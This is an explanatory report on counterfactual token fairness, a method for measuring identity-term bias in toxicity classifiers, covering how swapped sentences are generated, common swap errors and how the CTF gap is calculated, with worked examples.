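# Counterfactual token fairness: how the score is calculated, what it measures and what it misses

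## Why classifiers are tested by swapping the names of groups

Counterfactual token fairness (CTF) is a test for text classifiers. The tester replaces a word that names a social group with the name of another group and checks how much the classifier's output changes. An example from 2018 motivated the test. A classifier built to detect toxic comments, which scored text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

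Garg, Perot and colleagues reported the pair in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018 preprint, published 2019) and proposed counterfactual token fairness (CTF) to measure the problem. They were studying the detection of toxic comments in online discussion. The same classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.04, "Some people are Jewish" 0.28 and "Some people are Muslim" 0.46. None of the five sentences insults anyone.

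### What a toxicity classifier returns

A toxicity classifier assigns the text of a comment, x, a score, f(x), between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader would probably leave the discussion. The scoring rules come from training rather than being written by hand. Garg and colleagues trained a neural network on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic, adjusting the network until its scores matched those labels as closely as possible.

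The network does not produce the score directly. It first computes a logit, g(x), which can be any positive or negative number, and then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

f(x) = σ(g(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The logit is the natural logarithm of f(x) / (1 − f(x)), so a score of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and a score of 0.02 to about −3.9. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flattens toward both ends. According to a table in Google's *Logistic regression*, a lesson from its machine learning course, raising the logit from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0.50 to 0.731, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the score only from 0.982 to 0.993. A single word that shifts the logit by the same amount in two sentences can therefore change the score a lot in a borderline sentence and very little in one that already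 scores near 0 or 1.

A website usually needs a decision as well as a score, so its operators choose a decision threshold, c, and label comments "toxic" if they score c or more and "non-toxic" otherwise. Garg and colleagues used 0.5. At that threshold, the sentence about gay people is labeled toxic and the sentence about straight people is not, and the two labels would differ at any threshold above 0.02 and up to 0.98. The sentence about Muslims is labeled non-toxic at 0.5 but toxic at 0.4. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against using 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when one class is rare, as toxic comments generally are.

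The word "probability" needs some care. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that its scores match neither the severity of a comment nor the share of people who would call it toxic. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real forum resembles, and researchers then applied cut-offs such as 0.7 with little justification. A 0.98 from such a system expresses the model's confidence. It does not mean that 98 of every 100 comments with that score are toxic. (Perspective itself closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

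### How the word "gay" came to raise a score

Jigsaw's own researchers had met the problem before Garg and colleagues did. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the scores to the training data. They drew up a list of 51 identity terms, words that name social groups, and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments with how often it appeared in all comments. Some of their counts, with the ratio between the two columns added:

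| Identity term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

In a held-out sample of the same Wikipedia comments, 9.6% were toxic. If that rate also held in the training data, roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), against about 19% of those containing "muslim". The word "gay" was therefore good evidence of toxicity for a statistical model, much as a swear word would be. The problem was that the data had too few ordinary, friendly or boring uses of the word, not that the raters had made mistakes. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, which describes an audit of training data for a toxicity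 classifier with the same fault, reports that the toxic labels on comments with identity terms were correct. The networks that Dixon and colleagues trained could in principle have learned to use context, but with so few harmless examples, training did little to penalise them for treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Dixon and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the data. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the identity terms with the worst imbalance, and trained the model again. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages. They compared the versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". The variation between terms in the rate of false alarms fell by 29% with the chosen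 passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The models' ability to rank ordinary comments by toxicity hardly changed in either case. Imbalance was therefore one cause of the variation, but most of the variation remained, so it must have had other causes or needed more data to correct.

Dixon and colleagues said a model has *unintended bias* if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguished this from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high makes it harder to talk about gay people there. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, to the disadvantage of people who wrote something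 else. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may not affect any author. CTF, like the measures in Dixon and colleagues' paper, measures the model and not these consequences.

The problem persisted after the early models. When Fortune (2017) covered the bias in Perspective, Jigsaw replied that the technology was at an early stage and would "naturally improve over time". In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, using queries they ran between March and August 2024. They found that the services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test they gave Google's text moderation service 200 toxic and 200 harmless comments about Jewish people, and it marked 385 of the 400 as toxic.

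### Three definitions of fairness

Most people would agree that something is wrong with scores of 0.98 and 0.02. Saying exactly what is wrong requires a definition of fairness, and by 2018 researchers had several that were not equivalent.

*Group fairness* compares statistics across whole groups. The relevant version here is equality of odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced as "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it labels toxic) and the same true negative rate (the share of non-toxic comments it labels non-toxic) for every group. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 95% of non-toxic comments about Christians, it must also correctly label 95% of non-toxic comments about Muslims, and it must detect the same share of toxic comments about each group.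 A perfectly accurate classifier always meets this requirement. Hardt and colleagues were considering groups of people, such as loan applicants. For text, Garg and colleagues count a comment as belonging to a group if it contains the word for that group.

*Individual fairness* requires similar treatment for similar people, whatever group they belong to. If two applicants are equally creditworthy, a bank must give them nearly the same chance of getting the same credit card offer. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) require the distance between the outcomes two people can expect to be no greater than the distance between the people themselves. This is difficult to apply because someone has to decide, for each task, how alike two people are. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing the measure and the public arguing over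 it.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In their example, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, prefer them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges careful drivers of that race, even though its formula does not include race.

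Kusner and colleagues need a causal model to work out what a driver's predicted risk would have been if the driver were of a different race. The model is a set of equations for how race, temperament, car colour and accidents depend on one another. The researchers first infer the driver's hidden traits, such as aggressiveness, from what they can observe. Next, they change the driver's race in the equations. Then they recompute everything that race influences, including the colour of the car, and check whether the predicted risk has changed. The driver's temperament stays the same because race does not affect it in this model.

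### From a person to a word

CTF applies Kusner and colleagues' question to a sentence: what would the score have been if the comment had mentioned a different group? To answer it, Garg and colleagues replace "gay" with "straight", leave every other word alone and run the classifier again. The altered copy, x′, is a counterfactual of the original sentence, x. A classifier satisfies CTF for a given list of identity terms if its scores f(x) and f(x′) never differ by more than a stated tolerance, ε, for any sentence and any of its counterfactuals. Testers mostly report the average difference, called the CTF gap.

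CTF is a drastic simplification of counterfactual fairness. In the insurance example, changing a person's race also changes the colour of their car, whereas CTF swaps the name of the group and leaves the rest of the sentence as it was. "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church", although a person writing about Jews would more likely have written "temple". Garg and colleagues accept that their version is more limited than counterfactual fairness in general and call it a starting point. Its advantage is that a tester needs no causal model and no theory of what it would mean to change somebody's race while holding the rest of their life fixed, an idea that some social scientists think makes little sense.

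CTF is also close to individual fairness. When there are only two possible outcomes, one of the distances that Dwork and colleagues use between outcomes reduces to the difference between two probabilities, |f(x) − f(x′)|. CTF then amounts to their inequality plus the assumption that a sentence and its swapped copy are always at most ε apart. Deciding who is similar to whom is hard, and CTF simply assumes an answer, which is wrong for some sentences, such as "That's so gay", a common insult whose swapped copy, "That's so straight", is not one.

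Swapping words has a practical advantage over comparing error rates on real comments. Hartmann and colleagues, who used both methods in their 2025 audit, list two ways error rates can mislead. The human labels may be biased, so a classifier that reproduces the bias looks accurate. Or the comments about one group may include more borderline cases than the comments about another, so the classifier makes more mistakes there for reasons unrelated to the group. If the swap leaves the meaning neutral, a swapped pair avoids both problems, because the two sentences differ only in the swapped words and the tester doesn't need a label for either.

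CTF tests only how a classifier treats groups that the text mentions. A toxicity classifier of this kind receives only the text, so "I am a gay man" gets the same score whoever writes it. Dixon and colleagues chose to work on content partly because sites often have no demographic data on their authors and readers. Bias against authors also exists, and CTF can miss it completely. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that the classifier disproportionately flags African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no identity term to swap, in which case CTF cannot test it.

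## Making the altered sentences: word lists, swaps and their errors

Before comparing any scores, a tester needs a rule for producing the altered sentences. Garg and colleagues call this rule a counterfactual generation function, Φ, which takes a sentence, x, and returns the set of all its counterfactual sentences, Φ(x). A bad swap can change the score for reasons unrelated to bias, and any group the rule leaves out goes untested.

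### The generation function step by step

The rule starts from a list of identity terms, A. Garg and colleagues took 50 terms from Dixon and colleagues' work, of which 47 are single words and 3 have two words. For a pair of terms on the list, a and a′, the rule replaces every a in the sentence with a′ and every a′ with a. Call the result Φ(x; a, a′). If the sentence contains neither term, the result is the empty set, meaning that this pair produces no counterfactual. The full set combines the results for all pairs:

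Φ(x) = ⋃ Φ(x; a, a′), for all a ≠ a′ in A

A list of only three terms, "gay", "straight" and "Muslim", is enough to show how this works:

| Pair | "Some people are gay" | "Gay and straight people vote" |
|---|---|---|
| gay, straight | "Some people are straight" | "Straight and gay people vote" |
| gay, Muslim | "Some people are Muslim" | "Muslim and straight people vote" |
| straight, Muslim | none | "Gay and Muslim people vote" |

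"Some people are gay" has two counterfactuals, and "Gay and straight people vote" has three. The rule swaps one pair of terms at a time, so when a sentence names two groups, it never replaces both with new ones.

With all 50 terms, a sentence containing one single-word term has 49 counterfactuals. A sentence containing two has 97, because each term has 48 replacements and there is one version with the two terms swapped. Garg and colleagues used the two-word terms only as replacements, so a comment whose only identity term has two words is not tested. For their main measurements they used 35 of the single-word terms and held back the other 12, which leaves 34 counterfactuals for a sentence with one term.

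They also restricted the test to inputs of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because a swap in a short text is more likely to make sense. A longer comment may refer to the group again in other words or describe its customs, and the swap does not change those parts. The test therefore excludes every longer comment, however many identity terms it contains.

### Whose words are on the list

The rule can change only the words on its list, and the right words depend on the country. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, wrote a list of 85 terms for the Netherlands instead of translating an English one. They included terms for Moroccans, a prominent minority there, and left out Sikhs, whom they considered irrelevant to Dutch hate speech. To keep the list simple, they also left out plural nouns, so "Marokkanen" (Moroccans) is not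 on it.

In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, LinkedIn researchers Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) tried to lengthen the list automatically, starting from ten known pairs such as "man" and "woman". They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a row of numbers so that words from similar contexts have similar numbers. For each word in a known pair, they found the ten most similar words, and they combined every word from one set with every word from the other. They then compared the 500 nearest neighbours of each word in a new pair, and kept the pair only if the shared neighbours made up at least a quarter of all the distinct ones. The new pairs for "man" and "woman" include "father" and "mother", but also "guy" and "wife", "boy" and "person", and "him" and "girl", which turns "I met him" into "I met girl".

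Keyword matching also misses terms. *TIDE* (2023) found that annotation caught more of the identity terms in a text than keyword matching did.

A CTF gap therefore depends on the rule and word list used to make the swaps. For non-toxic comments, Garg and colleagues measured a gap of 0.140 and Wadhwa and colleagues one of 0.007, even though both trained the same type of neural network on the same collection of Wikipedia comments. This does not mean that one network is twenty times fairer than the other, because the lists differed and Garg and colleagues tested short comments from another forum where people mention social groups more often.

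### How a swap fails

Many identity terms have other meanings. If "white" and "black" are on the word list, a program may change "a white house" to "a black house", and any resulting change in the score doesn't measure racial bias. "Straight" is on Garg and colleagues' list, so "go straight home" becomes "go gay home". In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) give examples in which a person's white shirt becomes "an Asian shirt" and a white chess pawn attacking a black bishop becomes a black pawn. They note that some developers have left "black" and "white" off their lists for this reason, which avoids the errors but removes much of the test for racial bias.

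A swap can introduce grammatical errors even when the program has found the right word to replace. English "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a fixed replacement gets one of them wrong in "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule", which needs one of each. Replacing "he" with "they" can produce "they already is thinking". *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an earlier method that uses each word's part of speech, so it correctly turns "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". The method also leaves a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a person named in the text, so that Elizabeth, for example, is not called a king.

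*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a check of 500 sentences made by a plain dictionary swap of gendered words, in which 22 (4.4%) were incorrect, mostly because a pronoun no longer fitted a name. That error rate may be tolerable in training data, which the swaps were meant to produce, but it is less tolerable in a test that averages small differences. If each incorrect sentence moved the score by 0.2, errors at that rate would add about 0.009 to the average, which is more than the gap that Wadhwa and colleagues measured on non-toxic comments.

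Swapping words is harder in Dutch than in English because Dutch adjectives take endings, and the noun and adjective for many groups are different words. Bauer and colleagues found swaps that produced the equivalent of "pitiful Turkish" instead of "pitiful Turk". A dictionary that separated adjectives from nouns worked better, but it still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

Swaps also fail when other words in the sentence depend on the group named, as in "Jews go to church". The sentence is grammatical but odd, and the oddness may affect the score. The word "church", which the swap leaves in place, may also affect the classifier's output.

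The last kind of failure is easy to miss because the new sentence looks fine. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) points out that people mostly name a group when it is a minority. They write "transgender athletes" and "same-sex marriage", but just "athletes" and "marriage" for the majority. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" (not transgender) gives "cisgender athletes", a phrase that hardly anyone uses outside the debate about transgender athletes. Both sentences then evoke the same controversy, and if the classifier reacts to it, their scores may be close, which would hide the bias.

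### Replacing several words at once

An obvious way to fix a swapped sentence like "Jews go to church" is to change the place of worship too. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, compiled words and replacements for age, disability, race, nationality, gender and religion. The program finds every listed word in a text and replaces the words one at a time and in combination. It turns "She is going to church" into "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple".

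The number of altered versions grows quickly, since a text with k replaceable words, each with one replacement, has 2^k − 1 of them. Lohia limits the number by analysing the grammar and combining changes only within a clause. "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has four replaceable words and would have 15 altered versions, but this method leaves six, three for each clause. A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic sentences.

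Lohia compared this multi-word method with single swaps using the flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one counterfactual gets a different label. The rate rose from 3.11% to 4.38% on a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, from 2.9% to 4.73% on film reviews and from 0.36% to 0.65% on text messages labelled as spam or not. The multi-word set contains all the single-word versions, and a text counts as soon as one version flips, so the rate could not have gone down. Lohia concludes that the multi-word method outperforms single swaps, but the rise shows only that more attempts find more flips, and the added sentences may be no better as tests.

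Some of the word pairs are also doubtful. The lists replace "god" with "devil", "holy" with "unholy", "loser" with "winner" and "care" with "neglect". Lohia then also replaced words that had influenced the classifier's decision with their opposites, so that "He is a polite white man" became "She is a rude black woman". This raised the flip rate on the toxicity data slightly, to 4.52%. A toxicity classifier should change its output when "polite" becomes "rude", so an unknown share of these flips are correct responses to a changed meaning.

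### Four methods on the same 200 comments

Fryer and colleagues had people judge the altered sentences before using them. They also changed the task, requiring each counterfactual to remove every reference to the original group, including implied ones, while keeping the rest of the meaning. The counterfactual did not have to name another group.

They drew 200 comments that mention Islam from Civil Comments, a public collection of internet comments from 2015 to 2017. The comments were 10 to 45 words long, so nearly all would have been too long for Garg and colleagues' test. At most 10% of the original annotators had considered any of them toxic. Fryer and colleagues altered each comment in four ways:

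- Deletion removed every word on a list of terms connected with Islam.
- Substitution replaced the listed words with Christian counterparts, such as "mosque" with "church", "Koran" with "bible" and "hijab" with "cross".
- Polyjuice, a general program for varying sentences built on the small language model GPT-2, wrote 16 versions. For eight of them the researchers blanked out the listed words to show it where to make changes.
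- LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, received the instruction "make this not about Muslims" and wrote up to 16 versions.

For Polyjuice and LaMDA, automatic filters then picked the best version. Longer edits can keep the details of a sentence consistent. In a comment about Muslim women and headscarves, for example, LaMDA changed the women to Jewish men and the headscarves to yarmulkes.

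Three authors rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. They counted a sentence as usable if it was fluent, did not refer to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and scored at least 2 out of 4 for closeness in meaning. They then ran the usable sentences through Perspective API, leaving out Polyjuice because it had produced so few of them.

| Method | Sentences rated | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Usable | Average score change |
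|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Language model (LaMDA) | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | −0.15 |
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | not measured |

The minus signs mean that comments scored lower on average once they no longer mentioned Islam. Substitution produced the most usable sentences but showed only about half the effect of the other two methods. Fryer and colleagues suggest that this is because substitution stays within the subject of religion. If Perspective raised the score of any comment about religion, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would keep most of that increase and reveal only the difference between the two religions. Deleting the word, or rewriting the comment to be about something else, would remove the whole increase.

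The explanation is plausible, but the averages come from different sets of comments, with about 169 usable sentences for substitution, 119 for the language model and 66 for deletion. Deletion worked mostly on comments in which the listed word was an adjective that the sentence could do without, as in "the Muslim woman". Perspective may have reacted more strongly to the identity term in those comments than in the rest. A cleaner comparison would use only the comments on which all three methods succeeded. The figures are also averages of signed changes, in which a rise for one comment cancels a fall for another, so they are not CTF gaps.

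The researchers repeated the exercise on three other topics, with about 100 comments per topic for the language model but only 20 for substitution. The number of sentences used to calculate each average change is in brackets.

| Topic | Usable, substitution | Usable, language model | Change, substitution | Change, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 80% | 58.5% | −0.05 (16) | −0.15 (55) |
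| Judaism | 50% | 50.5% | −0.04 (10) | −0.11 (48) |
| Sexual orientation | 50% | 48.5% | −0.28 (10) | −0.25 (48) |
| Transgender people | 35% | 36.4% | −0.15 (7) | −0.10 (36) |

Substitution lost its advantage outside Islam. One reason is that nearly every word in the Islam list had a Christian counterpart, while words such as "Israel" and "transition" had no obvious replacement and stayed in the text. However, with 10 usable sentences out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The score changes come from even fewer sentences, and Fryer and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from them. They fit the explanation about religion, since substitution produced much smaller score changes than the language model for Islam and Judaism. For sexual orientation and transgender people it produced slightly larger ones, so simple swaps do not always reveal less bias.

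The language model could probably have done better, since the weak point was the automatic choice between its versions more than the writing. In 105 of 200 comments where the top-ranked version failed, one of the authors found a plausible version lower in the ranking, which would have raised the model's overall success rate to 75%. Another limit is that all three raters were white citizens of Western countries, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped which replacements seemed neutral to them.

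Perspective API was still running in early December 2026, although Jigsaw had said it would take no requests for access after February. Once the service closes at the end of December, nobody will be able to repeat the test on the same system.

### Rewriting with newer language models

A program can also learn to rewrite from human examples. Qian and colleagues hired 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages, then trained a language model on the resulting 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. The model receives a text, the word to change and the new group, and it rewrites whatever depends on that word. In a passage about Queen Victoria, when "her" had to refer to a man, the model also changed "queen" to "king", "Victoria" to "Victor" and "young woman" to "young man". Its output was closer to human rewrites than that of two rule-based tools, one of which wrote "kiss him friends cheek". The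 model still made small mistakes, such as "A Asian Austin Powers".

By 2025, researchers could ask a general-purpose language model for counterfactuals without training it first. Bauer and colleagues did this for Dutch comments with two prompts. One let the model choose the new group, and the other supplied their list of 85 terms. Both avoided some of the errors of plain swapping, for instance by writing "a black person" where a swap had produced "a black". But using the list brought back other swapping errors. The model changed "iemand zwart maken", an idiom for discrediting someone that literally means "to make someone black", into "to make someone white". It also turned "coming out as a woman" into coming out as young. Without the list, the model kept to gender in that sentence, but its free choice of group led to other mistakes. It once changed "red, black and green", the colours of a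 football club, into "student, teacher and principal".

Bauer and colleagues used the language model's sentences only as training data. To measure fairness, they inserted their 85 terms into 34 very short phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by the name of a group. Half of the phrases were toxic. Short templates are still useful for measurement because every term fits and the tester knows in advance that the label should stay the same.

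Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, also combine language models with fixed rules, but they study language models' answers to users rather than toxicity scores. They used an automated pipeline of language models to build about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and they labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Their training method also requires swapping the group in an answer without changing any other text. They do this with fixed rules, which turn "The female patient" into "The male patient" and the matching "She" into "He".

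### Groups that no listed word names

Readers can often tell which group a comment is about even when the comment never names it. Fryer and colleagues gave their raters three examples: Jack going on a date with his boyfriend, a woman wearing a hijab on stage, and a state trying to pass a "bathroom bill", a type of law aimed at transgender people. They added "hijab" to their word list. "Boyfriend" is harder to handle, because it implies that Jack is gay or bisexual only if the reader also knows that Jack is a man. Language models also handle such references poorly. On transgender topics, only 43.9% of LaMDA's rewrites were free of any explicit or implied reference to transgender people.

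Some writers deliberately hide which group they mean by using a dog whistle, a word or phrase with an ordinary meaning for most readers and a second meaning for a particular audience. "Globalist", for example, can mean a supporter of free trade, but some people use it as a code for Jews. Adding the word to the list would not help much, since the program would then swap the ordinary uses too. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) used language models to tell the two uses apart and collected 16,550 coded examples, so a generation function could in principle include such a step. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) showed that hateful sentences with dog whistles readily escape detection by Perspective API. CTF would not reveal this failure, because a classifier that gives a coded insult the same low score before and after a swap has a gap of zero.

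Word lists are least useful for detecting bias against the writer. A tester can vary the writer's identity if it appears in the text. Demir and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues (2025) added a statement such as "I am a woman" to otherwise identical answers. This changed which answers a reward model, a program that rates answers during training, preferred. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence of bias against African-American English, but a tester can't vary dialect by adding a statement, because dialect can involve spelling, grammar and vocabulary all at once. To make a counterfactual, the tester would have to rewrite the whole comment in another dialect without changing its meaning or tone. Even then, the tester could not tell from a different score which of the many changes had caused it.

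## From two scores to one number: the absolute difference and the average

The tester runs the classifier on all the altered sentences. With the main list of 35 terms that Garg and colleagues used, a comment that names one group yields 34 score differences, and a few thousand comments yield too many to read one by one. The CTF gap reduces them to a single number. The tester subtracts each counterfactual's score from the original's, takes the absolute value, and averages these values for each original sentence and then across sentences.

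For one sentence, x, the gap is the mean absolute difference over its counterfactuals:

gap(x) = (1 / |Φ(x)|) × Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, summed over every x′ in Φ(x)

Here |Φ(x)| is the number of counterfactuals. For a dataset, the tester averages these sentence gaps over the n sentences that have at least one counterfactual:

CTF gap = (1 / n) × Σ gap(x)

The calculation excludes comments with no listed identity term. Counting them as zeros would make a classifier look fairer on any forum where people rarely mention social groups. Each remaining comment has equal weight in the average, however many counterfactuals it has. A comment that names two of the 35 groups has 67 counterfactuals, so pooling all the pairs into one average would give it almost twice the weight of a comment that names one.

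### The five sentences worked through

We can do a full calculation with the five scores from the start of the report. Suppose the list contains only "gay", "straight", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Christian", and the dataset consists of the five sentences beginning "Some people are ...". Each sentence then has the other four as its counterfactuals. The table shows the absolute differences, with the average of each row in the last column.

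| Original | Score | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian | Sentence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | – | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.96 | – | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.26 | – | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.345 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.18 | – | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.42 | – | 0.405 |

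The CTF gap is the average of the last column, (0.78 + 0.42 + 0.345 + 0.39 + 0.405) / 5 = 0.468.

Averaging over pairs is a shorter way to get the same answer. Five terms form ten pairs, whose absolute differences add up to 4.68, and 4.68 / 10 is again 0.468. The two methods agree because every pair appears twice in the table, once for each of its terms. Statisticians call this quantity the Gini mean difference, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is.

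The pairwise calculation also appears under other names. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models that grade call centre workers from transcripts. They changed details such as the worker's name and averaged the absolute change in the model's scores over all pairs of versions. They call this average the mean absolute score difference. Some of their scores run from 0 to 100, so a difference of 5 on that scale corresponds to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale used here.

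The worst possible result here is 0.6, so 0.468 is more than three-quarters of the way to it. The average difference between five scores is largest when three of them are 1 and two are 0, or the reverse, and even then only six of the ten pairs differ. For a long list of scores, the maximum is barely above 0.5. The gap can come closer to 1 only if some terms occur in the original sentences more often than others. If every original were about gay people and scored 1, and every counterfactual scored 0, the gap would be 1.

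### Same classifier, different gap

With the same classifier and list, the result still depends on which sentences are in the dataset. The gap is 0.78 if the only sentence is "Some people are gay" and 0.345 if it is "Some people are Jewish". For a dataset of ten comments, eight with the "Christian" sentence and one each with "gay" and "Muslim", it is 0.441.

Changing the list has a larger effect. Without "gay", the gap for the remaining four sentences is 0.26. With only "straight" and "Christian" it is 0.02, and with only "gay" and "straight" it is 0.96. Without "Christian", which was one of the 12 terms that Garg and colleagues held back from their main list, the gap is 0.51.

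Their own measurements vary in the same way. They trained one network design ten times without correcting for bias and averaged the results. They used comments from a forum and artificial sentences built from templates, such as a name followed by "is a" and an adjective.

| Sentences tested | Gap, 35 main terms | Gap, 12 held-back terms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic forum comments | 0.140 | 0.091 |
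| Toxic forum comments | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Non-toxic template sentences | 0.180 | not reported |
| Toxic template sentences | 0.061 | not reported |

On forum comments, the gap is larger for toxic comments than for non-toxic ones with the main terms, but smaller with the held-back terms. It is also smaller for toxic text on the template sentences. Whether these networks appear more sensitive to group names in toxic text therefore depends on which terms and sentences are used. This makes the gap useful for comparing two classifiers on the same sentences with the same list of terms, but much less useful for describing a single classifier.

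### What the absolute value removes

If the classifier had scored "Some people are gay" at 0.02 and "Some people are straight" at 0.98, the CTF gap would still be 0.468. The absolute value removes the direction of every difference, so a tester can't tell from the gap which group the classifier treats as more toxic.

The sentence gaps can mislead about which group the classifier treats worse. "Some people are straight" has a larger gap (0.42) than "Some people are Muslim" (0.39), although the classifier treats straight people best. The gap for "straight" is large because its score is far below most of the others. The next table makes this visible by keeping the signs, showing how far each term's score lies above or below the other four on average.

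| Term | Sentence gap | Average signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.78 | +0.78 |
| straight | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Jewish | 0.345 | −0.095 |
| Muslim | 0.39 | +0.13 |
| Christian | 0.405 | −0.395 |

The signed differences always add up to zero when every term takes a turn as the original, because reversing a swap reverses the sign of its difference. A single overall figure therefore needs the absolute value, or something like it, and showing direction takes a separate figure for each term.

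Prabhakaran and his co-authors calculated such figures for people's names. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, started from a toxicity classifier that gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. They took 1,000 comments from each of four collections, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the name of a controversial public figure, and averaged the signed change for each name. In the Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. (Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, estimate direction with a regression instead.)

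Rises and falls in score cancel in a signed average, and this may have happened in Fryer and colleagues' figures. If a name raises the scores of half the comments by 0.3 and lowers the scores of the other half by 0.3, the average change is zero, so a tester needs the absolute difference as well.

The order of the two operations also matters. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech classifiers, measures "individual unfairness" by averaging the counterfactuals' scores first and then taking the absolute difference from the original, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. The "Jewish" sentence scores 0.28 and its four counterfactuals average 0.375, so its unfairness is 0.095, compared with a sentence gap of 0.345. Over all five sentences, the average is 0.364 instead of 0.468. Averaging first never gives a larger result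 than the CTF gap, and it gives the same result when there is only one counterfactual. Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of bias, and two of them, race (black or white) and gender (female or male), had only one counterfactual per sentence. Differences could cancel for religion, which had three groups (Christians, Muslims and Jews).

### What the average hides

A classifier whose scores differ by 0.05 on every pair has a gap of 0.05, and so does one whose scores differ by 0.50 on one pair in ten and not at all on the other nine. On a site that deletes comments scoring above a threshold, the first classifier's bias might affect few deletions, since few comments score within 0.05 of the threshold. The second could cause an ordinary comment to be deleted because of the group it names.

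A long list can hide a classifier's bad treatment of a single group, because adding terms that the classifier handles well lowers the CTF gap. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence 0.98 if it names one particular group and 0.02 if it names any other. If each term is used in turn as the original, only the pairs containing that group differ in score, and the gap for a list of k terms is 1.92 / k. That is 0.96 for two terms, 0.384 for five and 0.055 for 35, although the classifier treats the group equally badly in all three cases.

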